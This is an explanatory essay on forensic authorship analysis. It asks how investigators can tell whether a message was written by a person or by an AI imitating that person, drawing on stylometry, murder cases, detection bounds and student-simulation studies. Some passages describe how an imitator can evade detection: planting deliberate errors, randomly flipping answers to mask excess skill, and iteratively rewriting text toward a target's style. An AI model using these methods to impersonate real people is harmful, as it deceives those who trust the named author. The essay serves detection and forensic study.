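# Telling AI imitations apart from the people they imitate

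## Is it a machine, and is it this person?

Authorship analysis uses the language of a text to work out who wrote it. Scholars have long applied it to disputed books and essays, and since the 1960s linguists have also applied it to police confessions, ransom notes and messages sent from a dead person's phone. Its statistical branch, stylometry, mostly counts how often a writer uses certain small words, runs of letters or punctuation marks. Until recently, the other possible author was always human. Now a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can use some of a person's emails to write new ones in that person's name, and an AI agent can send them. Here, the target is the person whose writing is copied, and the imitator is the person or AI system that copies it.

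A reader who suspects such a message can ask whether a machine wrote it and whether this particular person did. AI-text detection addresses the first question. It needs no knowledge of the supposed author, because it measures traits common to machine prose. Author verification addresses the second. It compares the message with texts known to come from the target, called the reference sample, to judge whether one person wrote them all. Tim Grant, a forensic linguist at Aston University in Britain, draws a similar line in *Approaching questions in forensic authorship analysis*, where he separates the question "How was the text produced?" from how a text relates to comparison texts.

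A manager receives a message from the account of an employee called Ruth: "cant make 3 oclock, trains stuck, will ring tmrw". If Ruth's brother typed it, a perfect detector of machine text would pass it because a human wrote it, but a perfect authorship verifier would reject it because Ruth didn't. If a model trained on ten years of Ruth's messages wrote it, copying her missing apostrophes, the verifier may accept it even though the detector flags it. And if Ruth typed three blunt lines and asked a chatbot to make them polite, the detector will flag a message she meant to send.

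An investigator therefore has at least four explanations to compare.

| Explanation | Did a machine produce the words? | Does the style match the target's? |
|---|---|---|
| The target wrote it alone | No | Yes, allowing for haste, mood and audience |
| The target wrote it with AI help | Some or most of them | Less, the more the tool rewrote |
| An AI imitated the target | Yes | As far as the imitation succeeds |
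| Another human imitated the target | No | As far as the imitation succeeds |

AI help and AI imitation are the hardest pair to separate. Both put machine-made sentences under the target's name, and they differ in who asked for the sentences and who approved them. Counting words does not settle that. The difficulty is older than AI. *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Grant, 2022) uses the scholar Harold Love's division of authorship into supplying the sources, wording the text, revising it and putting a name to it, each of which can be done by a different person. Russia attacked a US$50 billion arbitration award to former owners of the oil company Yukos partly on the ground that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half of its sections. The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated the award in 2020, rejecting this objection because the arbitrators had taken responsibility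 for the assistant's drafts. Similar reasoning would cover an employee who reads a chatbot's draft and signs it.

### How stylometry works

The classic evidence is function words, such as "the", "of" and "by", which carry grammar more than content. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace made them famous in 1964 with their study of the Federalist Papers, eighteenth-century essays defending the US constitution. The computational linguist Shlomo Argamon, whom Grant quotes, says function words are useful because their frequency varies little with topic (though it does vary with genre) and because writers mostly do not control it consciously, which ought to make it hard to fake.

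Software also counts character n-grams, which are all the runs of n characters in a text, including spaces. Grant's example is the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, where the eleven-character run "it was the " occurs three times in the first four clauses, or four if you ignore capitalization. These runs reflect many habits at once, such as a favourite tense, through its endings, or a preference for "of" over an apostrophe and s. Many have no linguistic meaning, which is awkward in court, where an expert has to explain what one author does that another does not.

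Punctuation, spelling and recurring phrases can also help identify a writer. They are part of what linguists call an idiolect, one person's habitual way of using language. In 1995, relatives of Theodore Kaczynski noticed that his writing resembled the manifesto of the Unabomber, then an unidentified serial bomber. The FBI compared the manifesto with Kaczynski's letters at more than six hundred points, including some almost identical sentences, and obtained a warrant to search his cabin.

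The newest tools leave the choice of features to a neural network. Trained on many texts by many authors, the network turns each text into a list of numbers, called a style embedding, so that texts by one author lie closer together than texts by different authors. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tried six such networks on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists point the same way. With the best network, the average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two reviews by different people. A cut-off of about 0.26 best separated the two kinds of pair. However, it is hard to tell which writing habit produced a given distance.

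All of these methods need a reference sample, because a comma rate or a distance of 0.3 can only be interpreted by comparison. Grant's *TXT 4N6* (2013) says every such comparison assumes that the author's style is consistent enough across the relevant texts and differs enough from those of the other possible authors. A verifier must also assume that the sample represents how the target writes, which Grant's 2022 book calls "an assumption without foundation", though a necessary one. This assumption is weakest when there is only one known text. A person's emails are also a poor guide to their text messages. Standard methods work poorly below about 500 words, and the criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words.

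### Error rates and the weight of evidence

Any yes-or-no method makes two kinds of mistake. For a detector, the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags as AI, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses. A verifier can likewise attribute a stranger's text to the target or reject a text that the target wrote. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a company that screens 10,000 human-written emails will wrongly flag about 100 of them.

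Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare methods without fixing a cut-off. For a detector, it is the chance that a random AI text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. For a verifier, it is the chance that a random same-author pair looks more alike than a random different-author pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; the best network in Gupta and Ishihara's test reached 0.96. A method with a high AUROC can still have a poor error rate at the strict cut-off needed for an accusation, and its AUROC applies only to texts like those in the test.

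British courts learned to ask for such figures after a bad experience with a technique called CUSUM. It plotted the length of each sentence against its number of two- and three-letter words, and a gap between the two lines was supposed to indicate a second author. Defence teams used it successfully in several cases from 1991, and it helped convince the Court of Appeal in London that one conviction was wrongful. Academic studies then showed that it both indicated second authors where there were none and missed real ones. By 1998 Crown prosecutors had official guidance that treated all linguistic evidence of authorship as unreliable.

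A bare yes or no also discards information, and reformers in forensic science want experts to weigh the evidence under two rival explanations instead. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. If "tmrw" appears in half of Ruth's messages and in one in a hundred of other people's, finding it in a disputed message is fifty times more probable if Ruth wrote the message than if a random stranger did. A habit that everybody shares gives a ratio near 1 and adds nothing, however well it matches. Probability theory has rules for combining many such features.

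How strongly "tmrw" points to Ruth depends heavily on who else might have written the text. It is strong evidence if the alternative is a random stranger, but very weak evidence if the alternative is someone copying her messages, because the copyist would use it too. A tool that checks a disputed text against a pool of ordinary writers compares Ruth with strangers but not with a copyist.

### "Too good to be hers"

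Less formally, people who know the target often go by whether a message is better than anything the target could have written. This over-competence takes two forms that are easy to confuse. One is excess skill, as when Ruth, who has never studied law, sends a flawless analysis of a lease, or a weak club player produces a game of chess at grandmaster strength. The other is excess polish or variety of language. Ruth could easily have come up with the content, but the spelling is perfect, the vocabulary is wide and phrases are rarely repeated. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found this kind of excess variety when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, imitated ordinary people. Either form can occur without the other, since a model can put an expert argument into clumsy sentences or a trivial one into immaculate prose. Readers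 can often judge skill directly, but they may need a computer to detect excess variety.

Something close to the polish test is as old as forensic linguistics. Britain hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for the murder of his baby daughter, partly based on a confession that police officers had taken down. Evans was largely illiterate. In 1968 the linguist Jan Svartvik published a study showing that the incriminating passages had significantly more of certain clause patterns, which he associated with police language, than the rest of the statements. By then Evans had been pardoned, after an inquiry to which Svartvik's analysis contributed.

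Over-competence counts against only one of the four explanations, that the target wrote the text alone. Help from a chatbot, a colleague or a spellchecker can also produce it, and so can an extra hour of care. An imitator can also hide it by making deliberate mistakes. Roemling and Grieve (2024), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, describe an American ransom note with instructions to use "the green trash kan on the devil strip". The writer misspelt "can" but got harder words right, and the bad spelling turned out to be a disguise. The key clue was "devil strip", a phrase that people use mainly around Akron, Ohio, and that the writer apparently never thought to hide.

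### Killers who wrote as their victims

The best-documented imitations of private individuals come from murder cases in which the killer kept using the victim's phone or email account. After fifteen-year-old Danielle Jones disappeared in England in 2001, people kept receiving messages from her phone. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard argued that she was unlikely to have written them, and in 2002 a jury convicted her uncle, Stuart Campbell. Coulthard gave similar evidence about Jenny Nicholl, who disappeared in 2005. She usually wrote "my" and "myself", while her lover David Hodgson wrote "me" and "meself", which is how people in the north of England often pronounce the words. In that and eight other features, the last messages from her phone matched his habits and not hers. A jury convicted Hodgson in 2008, although nobody had found her body.

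Coulthard chose those features by expert judgment, and Grant saw a risk that an analyst who knows whom the police suspect may notice the features that support that suspicion. He tried to reduce that risk in the case of Christopher Birks, who killed his wife Amanda in January 2009, set fire to their house and used her phone to make it seem that she had been alive that afternoon. Grant took 165 messages that he could reasonably treat as Amanda's and 203 of Christopher's. He coded 154 spellings, abbreviations and other features, dropped those that occurred fewer than ten times, and kept only those that one spouse used in at least twice as many messages as the other. This left 18 features. Only Christopher wrote "wiv" for "with", in 15 messages, and only Amanda wrote "ad" for "had", in 13. Christopher used commas in 87 messages and Amanda in 5.

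At 12:39 on the day of the fire, a friend received this from Amanda's phone: "Am talkin wiv chris, am confused. Ur 2 young 4me." It has three of Christopher's habits and none of hers. Of the sixteen messages that followed, eleven matched his habits or conflicted with hers, three mixed the habits of both, and two had none of the listed habits. This result is less tidy than the story usually suggests, and Grant's conclusion was cautious. He wrote that some of the messages were distinct from Amanda's earlier style and consistent with Christopher's, a style that "a limited number of people" would share, but he did not name an author. Christopher Birks pleaded guilty just before his trial.

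Jamie Starbuck went further and studied his victim's style. He killed his wife Debbie in 2010, then spent almost three years emailing her family and friends, posing as her. He had noticed that she was fond of semicolons, so he used them too. A judge jailed him for 30 years in 2013, according to LCCSA's *Killer* (2013), a press item from an association of London criminal solicitors. Grant and Jack Grieve divided the work on the emails. Grieve did the analysis, and they restricted the flow of texts to him to limit confirmation bias (Grant and Grieve, 2022, *The Starbuck Case*).

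Jamie rarely used semicolons in his own emails, Debbie used many, and the disputed emails used them even more often than Debbie did, so a simple count would have pointed to her. But a semicolon can join two full clauses, separate items in a list or replace a comma, and writers settle into some of these uses without thinking about it. The disputed emails used semicolons in the ways Jamie did. Roemling and Grieve conclude that he deliberately used more of them but missed the grammatical pattern in Debbie's use.

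He made two mistakes here, overusing the mark and putting it in the wrong constructions. Anyone who counts can correct the first, but correcting the second requires seeing the rule that Debbie followed, probably without knowing it herself. Some verification software tests for this kind of rule. LambdaG, one of the methods that Zeng and Nini used, first replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels to remove the topic. It then calculates how probable the remaining pattern is under a model of the target's grammar, compared with models of other people's. Text that copies a mark at the right rate but in the wrong constructions should score badly.

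These cases are a biased sample, since an imitation that nobody doubted leaves no court record, and Starbuck's imitation of his wife for years convinced people who knew her well. The cases also involve human forgers, and the usual reasons for trusting stylometry against disguise are about humans too. Argamon argues that writers do not consciously control their function words. Grant and his colleague Nicci MacLeod suggest that people give themselves away in the higher-level features of a text, such as its organisation and purpose, because they notice those less. Both arguments depend on the limits of human attention. A language model learns by predicting each piece of text from what comes before it, so its input includes the grammar around a semicolon as well as the semicolon itself. It may still fail to use that information when someone asks it to write as Debbie, but Starbuck's failure is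 no reason to expect that.

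## What probability theory says about telling two writers apart

An imitator more careful than Jamie Starbuck would leave smaller traces, and at some point they would be too small for any method to find. Probability theory can locate that point regardless of which features a method uses. It represents a writer as a probability distribution, which lists every text the writer might produce in a given situation and the probability of each.

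The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the gap between each text's two probabilities, ignoring the sign. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both writers. It equals the largest possible difference between how often the two writers' texts pass the same yes-or-no test. If Ruth uses "tmrw" in 50% of her messages, an imitator uses it in 40%, and their messages are alike in every other way, the TV is 0.1, because checking for "tmrw" separates the two by ten percentage points and no other test separates them by more.

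### The ceiling for a single text

A detector or verifier with a fixed cut-off is also a yes-or-no test, so the share of imitations it catches can exceed the share of genuine texts it wrongly flags by at most the TV. At a TV of 0.1, a verifier that wrongly rejects 1% of Ruth's own messages catches at most 11% of the imitations.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this limit into a ceiling on the AUROC. Imagine moving the cut-off and plotting the share of imitations that the detector catches against the share of genuine texts that it flags. Guessing produces a diagonal line. The best conceivable curve runs above the diagonal by exactly the TV until it reaches 100%, and the area under it is the ceiling:

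AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and catching 90% of imitations while flagging 1% of genuine texts requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Even the best detector may fall short of the ceiling. In the "tmrw" example, where one word is the only clue, its AUROC is 0.55. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses the same limit as an error rate. If genuine texts and imitations are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, or 45% at a TV of 0.1. It reaches zero only if the two writers could never produce the same text, which is unlikely for messages like "see you at 3".

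Nobody in this debate disputes the mathematics, but the size of the total variation distance (TV) is uncertain because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV falls as models improve. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word by its group, and compared the resulting sequences for web text and for GPT-2, an OpenAI model family from 2019. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. This is weak evidence about a present-day imitator of one person, because GPT-2 is old, the comparison was with web text in general, and grouping words hides differences, so the true distances were probably larger than the estimates.

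### What more texts can do

A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the ceiling applies to one observation, and an investigator may have many. If the TV for one text is above zero, there must be some set of texts that one writer produces more often than the other. In Ruth's case it is the messages with "tmrw". The investigator can count how many of the disputed texts fall into that set and see whether the share is closer to Ruth's 50% or the imitator's 40%. For n independent texts by one writer, the chance that the share strays halfway towards the other writer's is at most e^(−n × TV²/2), which shrinks quickly as n grows. From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derived the number of texts that is enough to reach an AUROC of A:

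n ≥ (1/TV²) × ln(2/(1 − A))

At a TV of 0.1, the first factor is 100. For an AUROC of 0.9, the second is ln 20, about 3, so 300 texts are enough.

| AUROC wanted | Texts by the formula, TV = 0.1 | Messages needed in the "tmrw" example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 300 | about 80 |
| 0.95 | 369 | about 130 |
| 0.99 | 530 | about 265 |

The right-hand column, which uses a normal approximation, is lower because the formula is cautious. The formula's derivation assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, which is not true in general, but the bound on straying shares is loose enough to make up for this error.

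The number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the distance. For an AUROC of 0.9, the formula gives about 1,200 texts at a TV of 0.05 and about 30,000 at 0.01. Starbuck wrote as his wife for almost three years, so an investigator would have had plenty of material. Someone who uses Ruth's name to request one bank transfer leaves a single text, so the AUROC ceiling of 0.595 applies.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real passages. Giving a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. However, the machine passages came from GPT-2, which was not imitating a specific person.

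The guarantee also requires independent texts. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that the sentences of a document are correlated and that a large number of samples is often unavailable. Thirty messages that Ruth sends in one afternoon about one appointment may all contain "tmrw" for the same reason, so they carry much less information than thirty messages from different months. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of the theorem for dependent texts, in which ρ is the weight given to the average of the earlier texts in predicting the next one. The larger ρ is, the more texts are needed. If all the texts form a single chain, the derivation works only while ρ is below about half the TV, which means below 0.05 when the TV is 0.1. Above that, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of texts.

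Detection also takes more texts when a person and an AI agent share an account. If Ruth writes half of the messages and the agent writes the other half, the distance between the whole batch and Ruth's own writing is half what it would be if the agent had written them all, so by the formula a detector needs four times as many texts. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) has a similar theorem for single documents: a detector needs more sentences when more passages of a machine text are human-like.

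Finally, the formula assumes a fixed TV, but an imitator can improve. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that rewrites machine text one sentence at a time to bring it closer to a particular person's writing. After enough rewriting, the remaining error comes from estimating the person's habits, and it falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of that person's texts available to the program. The proof assumes that one number describes how the person chooses between phrasings on every topic, which is surely untrue of real writers. But if the TV did shrink at this rate, 1/TV² would grow in proportion to m, so an investigator would need twice as many disputed messages if the imitator had twice as many of Ruth's.

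The reply that many samples make detection possible is right about any imitator whose writing keeps some fixed difference from the target's, and real imitators have not yet closed the gap completely. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) found that imitations that evaded detectors one at a time became distinguishable again as documents accumulated.

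### Distance from Ruth, or from people in general

Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the "human" distribution in their theorem can be that of one person. This choice can greatly change how far an imitator is from the "human" distribution. If Ruth uses "tmrw" in 50% of her messages and other people use it in 1% of theirs, an imitator who uses it in 40% is 0.1 away from Ruth on this feature and 0.39 away from everyone else. A detector that flags messages containing "tmrw" as AI-written would flag the imitator often, but Ruth even more often.

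Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that human writing has no single distribution. A university marking an essay has to ask whether this student wrote it, usually without knowing how this student writes. Garland shows that if the university insists on a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the share of machine-written essays the detector catches can be at most 0.01 plus the TV distance between the machine's text and the nearest human writer. If that distance is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of machine-written essays. This would hold even if AI models stopped improving, because the overlap comes from the variety among students. An imitator makes detection harder still, because it deliberately tries to make Ruth the nearest writer.

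A reference sample helps because the investigator can compare the disputed messages with an estimate of Ruth's writing instead of with human writing in general. Garland recommends that universities build writing profiles from several submissions. But the estimate has its own error. If Ruth's true rate for "tmrw" is 50% and the investigator has 25 of her messages, the standard error of the estimated rate is ten percentage points, as large as the gap between Ruth and the imitator. With 100 messages it is five points, and with 2,500 it is one point. Collecting more disputed messages doesn't reduce this error. Even if they establish beyond doubt that the sender uses "tmrw" 40% of the time, the investigator still won't know whether Ruth's own rate is 40% or 50%.

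An investigator also cannot assume that an imitation is perfect because a verifier fails to detect it. Garland notes that a classifier's accuracy on a balanced test gives only a lower bound on the TV. Ignoring sampling error, an accuracy of 55% implies a TV of at least 0.1, but an accuracy of 50% may just mean that the classifier is bad.

The imitator may also have more of Ruth's writing than the investigator has. Rivera Soto and colleagues respond that schools, journals and online platforms often already hold many texts by the same person. That is true of a school checking a student's essay, but less obviously true of a stranger who received one email.

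### A perfect score as evidence

The over-competence test can use the same arithmetic. Suppose that someone answers twenty questions in Ruth's name and gets them all right, that Ruth normally gets 68.7% right and that an unrestrained model gets 98.5%. Those are the average scores that Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured for Norwegian schoolchildren and for a Google model that was supposed to answer like one. If the questions are independent and equally hard, Ruth gets a perfect score with probability 0.687^20, about 1 in 1,800. The model does so with probability 0.985^20, or 74%. The likelihood ratio is

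(0.985/0.687)^20 ≈ 1,350

in favour of the model over Ruth working alone. That is strong evidence, but it depends on how often the imitator chooses to be right.

| Imitator's success rate | Likelihood ratio for 20 out of 20, imitator against Ruth alone |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | about 1,350 |
| 90% | about 220 |
| 80% | about 21 |
| 68.7% | 1 |

If an imitator answers correctly at Ruth's own rate, the ratio is 1 for every possible score, so the total gives no evidence about who answered. An imitator can also weaken the evidence a lot without matching her rate. If the investigator is looking for a model that gets 98.5% of answers right, one wrong answer lowers the ratio from 1,350 to 45, and a second lowers it to 1.5. Such a model rarely gets an answer wrong, so each wrong answer is strong evidence for Ruth.

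Assuming that the questions are equally difficult is fairly harmless here. If Ruth gets 95% of the easy half right and 42.4% of the hard half, her average is still 68.7%, but her chance of a perfect score drops to about 1 in 8,900 and the ratio rises to about 6,600. Dependence between questions tends to make a perfect score more likely and lower the ratio. If all the questions are about sailing and Ruth sails, a perfect score is much less surprising.

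Ruth's success rate matters more. The 68.7% is an average over many children, and a child who normally gets 95% right has a better than one-in-three chance of a perfect score, which would make the ratio about 2. An investigator with only twenty of Ruth's earlier answers can estimate her rate with a standard error of about ten points. If her true rate is 79%, the ratio is about 80, not 1,350.

Suppose Ruth gave the questions to the same model and copied out its answers. The probability of a perfect score is again 74%, so the likelihood ratio between an imitator and Ruth with AI help is exactly 1, no matter how many questions are asked.

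How likely each explanation is after seeing the score also depends on how common it was beforehand. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. If 1% are AI-written, only 16% of the same detector's flags are correct.

The effect is even larger with three explanations. Suppose that, of 10,000 question sheets, 9,499 come from people who worked alone with Ruth's success rate, 500 from people who used a model, and one from an imitator. About 5 of the people who worked alone will get a perfect score, as will about 370 of those who used a model, and the imitator has a 74% chance of getting one. There is then a nearly 99% chance that a perfect sheet was not the person's own unaided work, but only about a 1 in 500 chance that it came from an imitator. These numbers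 are invented, but wherever getting help is far more common than impersonation, a sheet that seems "too good to be hers" will usually come from someone who got help.

### Supplying skill and withholding it

Showing skill is better evidence of identity than lacking it. A brilliant legal analysis in a brilliant lawyer's name rules out an unaided amateur, who couldn't have written it, but a clumsy analysis in a clumsy lawyer's name rules out nobody, because a skilled imitator can write badly on purpose. Skill rules out fewer imitators as models improve, because an amateur can use a strong model to write the analysis. It still works as evidence for anything the target can do and the model can't, such as recalling a private conversation.

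Withholding skill takes no extra ability, but the imitator must know how good the target is and match that level, and plain instructions often fail to make it do so. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to simulate individual students. When simply asked to play a student, the model got about 50% of the questions right on a Chinese mathematics dataset where the real pupils got 83%. On a Brazilian science exam, it got about 82%, while the real students got 39%.

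Their own system has the model predict, in the third person, what a particular student will do next and where that student will go wrong, then write an answer that fits the prediction. This nearly eliminated the gap in average accuracy on the Chinese dataset, where the simulated students got 82.8% right and the real ones 83.1%. But a simulated student and the real one had the same result, right or wrong, on only 75% of the questions, and unrelated mistakes would produce about 72% agreement at those averages. The margin over chance was larger on the Brazilian exam, with 63% agreement against an expected 52%, and on a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, with 61% against 51%. Some of that gain may come from knowing which students are weak overall rather than which questions each of them misses.

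Jiang and colleagues could compare the mistakes themselves in two sets of tutoring conversations. They counted a real error as reproduced only if the simulated student made an error that another model labelled as involving the same type of knowledge, the same step and the same cause. The system reproduced 31.5% of the errors in one set and 56.5% in the other. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated students in that set made many errors, and only about a quarter of them matched a real one.

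Mistakes on the wrong questions can be strong evidence of imitation even when the total score is right. In the earlier version where Ruth gets 95% of the easy questions and 42.4% of the hard ones, an imitator that gets 68.7% of both has the same average, but it makes too many mistakes on the easy questions and too few on the hard ones. Over twenty questions, the imitator's typical answer sheet (taking the geometric mean) is about 140 times more probable under its own pattern than under Ruth's. This test requires a record of which questions Ruth finds hard, like the record chess players leave in their games. An imitator with the same record can put its mistakes where hers would be.

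## Whether models imitating weaker people perform too well

Most experiments on whether models can make mistakes in the same places as a particular person come from education. Researchers build simulated pupils for trainee teachers to practise on, or to try out test questions before real children see them. A simulated pupil has to be weak in a believable way, and so does an AI agent that poses as Ruth and is asked about tenancy law.

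*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be broadly capable and to correct itself, then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so its mistakes tend to look like an expert's slips instead of a novice's misunderstandings. If they are right, over-competence is a limit on imitation. But it could instead be a default habit that disappears with better instructions or a different set-up, in which case investigators could rely on it for much less time.

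### Fifth-graders who are nearly always right

Balog and Bakken used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, who read short texts and answered multiple-choice, true-or-false and checkbox questions about them. They set aside half of the classes to measure natural variation. They created a simulated pupil for each of the 1,198 pupils in the other half and gave it the same questions. They prompted the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and warned it that the pupil "may not always answer correctly".

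The Google model that averaged 98.5% against the pupils' 68.7% scored highest of the six models tested, and the lowest scorer got 95.6%. Translating the prompt into Norwegian barely changed the result for the two models on which Balog and Bakken tried it. They also compared how the scores were spread, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap. The scores of two halves of the real pupils were 0.006 apart. The models' scores were between 0.634 and 0.773 away from the pupils', while random guessing was closer, at 0.518, although it got 37.8% of the answers right. The guessers' scores varied, whereas nearly all the simulated pupils scored close to full marks.

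Some of this probably comes from the prompt. Pupils' success rates on the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions cluster between 70% and 80%, so the typical pupil's answer to most questions is correct. A model that always gave the most typical answer would score far above the typical pupil. Real pupils also differ in ability, but Balog and Bakken described the same average child 1,198 times, so even a model that followed the prompt perfectly would probably produce scores that vary too little.

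A revised prompt described a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right and makes mistakes on the harder ones. With this prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still scored an average of 27.7 percentage points above the pupils, compared with 27.9 before. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gap fell from 28.5 points to 7.3.

### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken's own solution was to limit the information the model can use to answer questions. In their simulator, the model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it, without answering anything. The program then deletes the text, and the model has to answer the questions from those facts. The limit of four comes from psychological estimates that adults can hold about four items in working memory and that children of this age hold no more. In a second version, the model sees the question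 while it picks facts but may keep only two.

| Who answers | Gap to pupils' average, ordinary prompt | Gap with four facts | Match with which questions pupils find hard, ordinary prompt | Match with four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 points | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
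| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | | 0.41 | |
| The other half of the pupils | 2.6 | | 0.90 | |

The memory limit closed most of the gap in average score between the models and the real pupils. For the two best models, the remaining gap was almost as small as the difference between one half of the pupils and the other. The spread of scores also became more like the pupils'. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the divergence from the pupils fell from 0.713 to 0.086.

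The last two columns of the table give the correlation, across questions, between the real pupils' success rates and the simulated pupils'. A value of 1 means that both find the same questions hard. The four-fact simulators had a lower correlation than random guessing. Guessing does fairly well because children find checkbox questions hardest, and a guesser has to get every box right on those. The two-fact version did better, reaching 0.46 with Llama 3.3 70B, but that model's average score was 23.8 points too high. None of these set-ups came near the 0.90 correlation between two groups of real children.

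Balog and Bakken also randomly changed correct answers to wrong ones in a model's nearly perfect results until the average score almost exactly matched the pupils'. This reduced the divergence to about 0.10, but the mistakes tended to be on different questions from the ones the pupils got wrong. An imitator can therefore hide an excessive total score with a few lines of code.

It did not matter much which facts the simulator kept. Results were about as good when the model listed twelve and the program kept four at random. Balog and Bakken say that they limited how much the model could use and did not reproduce how a child reads. A real ten-year-old may remember unimportant facts or misunderstand important ones, while the simulator stores accurate paraphrases of sensible facts.

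### A pupil who has to keep a misconception

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined simulated pupils who talk with a teacher. Each pupil has a written profile of what they know and what they get wrong. Raphael, a third-grader, always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so he believes 325 − 74 is 351. If the teacher explains the correct method, he may follow it for a moment, but he is supposed to go back to his own on the next problem.

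Xu and colleagues use the term competence leakage for a response that shows more ability than the pupil's profile allows. One pupil, Raphael, always takes the smaller digit from the larger when subtracting. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, he should have said 315, but the simulator gave the correct answer, 295. They call this knowledge leakage. They use metacognition leakage for cases where the simulated pupil recognizes a misconception he is not supposed to notice, or learns when he should not, as when Raphael tells the teacher what he was doing wrong.

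Xu and colleagues used 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils. Human annotators had marked 488 of the pupils' 3,339 utterances, about one in seven, as violating the profile. This overstates how often simulators fail, because Xu and colleagues picked only conversations with at least one violation. Knowledge leakage accounted for 36.5% of the violations in a first-grade addition scenario, 66.9% in Raphael's subtraction scenario and 55.4% in a fifth-grade science scenario. Metacognition leakage accounted for 7.7%, 12.4% and 10.7%, respectively. So at most 44% of the violations in the addition scenario were cases of too much competence. The rest included cases where the simulated pupil could not do something that the profile said it could.

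Xu and colleagues then took leaks from the subtraction and science scenarios, which had both run on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat, and checked how often a model would violate the profile again at the same point. They gave it the teacher's question in four ways.

| What the model received | Subtraction: repeat violations by GPT-5.3-chat | Science: repeat violations by GPT-5.3-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question that had triggered the leak | 61.7% | 21.6% |
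| The earlier conversation, pasted into its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model's own earlier answers | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The single question gave the lowest rate in four of Xu and colleagues' five model set-ups. They suggest that a conversation creates a conflict between keeping the misconception and responding helpfully to the teacher. The replayed history may also have raised the rate. The chosen conversations averaged almost four violations each, so the earlier turns will sometimes have contained another slip, and a model that continues consistently will slip again. That would explain why the rate fell when the model wrote its own history. Either way, one well-judged answer is weak evidence that an imitator can keep up the imitation through a long exchange, where it has more chances to fail.

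These percentages are fairly noisy. Four language models judged the new answers. Humans reviewed about 200 answers on which at least three of the models agreed, and accepted 81% of the verdicts. The subtraction and science figures also seem to be based on 60 and 51 runs, which would mean about 20 and 17 cases tried three times each.

### Whether stronger models are better or worse at this

In Balog and Bakken's tests, more capable models imitated children less realistically. In Xu and colleagues' tests, which compared GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.5, more capable models generally leaked less excess ability. The first result suggests that excess ability becomes a clearer sign of an AI imitator as models improve, while the second suggests that it becomes a weaker one.

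Balog and Bakken's result is weaker than it sounds. With the ordinary prompt, every model scored close to full marks, and the weakest made about three more mistakes per hundred questions than the strongest. Those mistakes were probably accidental, and a model that makes fewer of them will look less like a child without being any worse at acting like one. With the memory limit, there was no clear trend. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points from the pupils, and the much older Mixtral was 12.4 points from them.

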